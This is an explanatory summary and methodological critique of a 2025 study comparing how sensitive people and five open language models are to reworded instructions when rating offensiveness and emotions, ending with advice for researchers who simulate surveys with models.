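Psychologists have long known that people's answers depend on how a question is worded, so a model whose answers never changed with the wording would be an unrealistic stand-in for a person. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and five open models the same reworded instructions for two tasks, rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion in it. Ten people rated each text under each set of instructions, and each model answered 100 times.

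Both people and models changed their answers when the instructions offered a different set of labels. Typing errors and reversed label order affected people less than models. When the task was naming emotions, adding "Be careful with your answer" affected people much more than models.

The team measured how far each rewording shifted answers from those given under the basic instructions, on a scale where 0 means no shift. The average shift was 0.33 for people and 0.22 for models. The figure for people is probably higher because any two groups of only ten people will differ somewhat even with identical instructions. The shifts varied much less across rewordings for people (standard deviation 0.04) than for models (0.16), which the team takes as a sign that people are less brittle.

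That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the team tested people on the rewordings that had moved the models most and least, which guarantees a wide spread for the models. Each set of instructions also went to a different group of people, who each rated 20 texts. The significance tests treated every text as independent, so some apparent effects of wording on people may be differences between the groups.

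Both tasks are subjective, and the team recommends repeating the comparison on questions with clearer answers. They also found that models' ratings were generally closer to people's when both had received the same instructions. Researchers simulating a survey should therefore give the model the wording that real respondents saw, and check that changing the wording shifts simulated and real answers in the same direction and by about the same amount.
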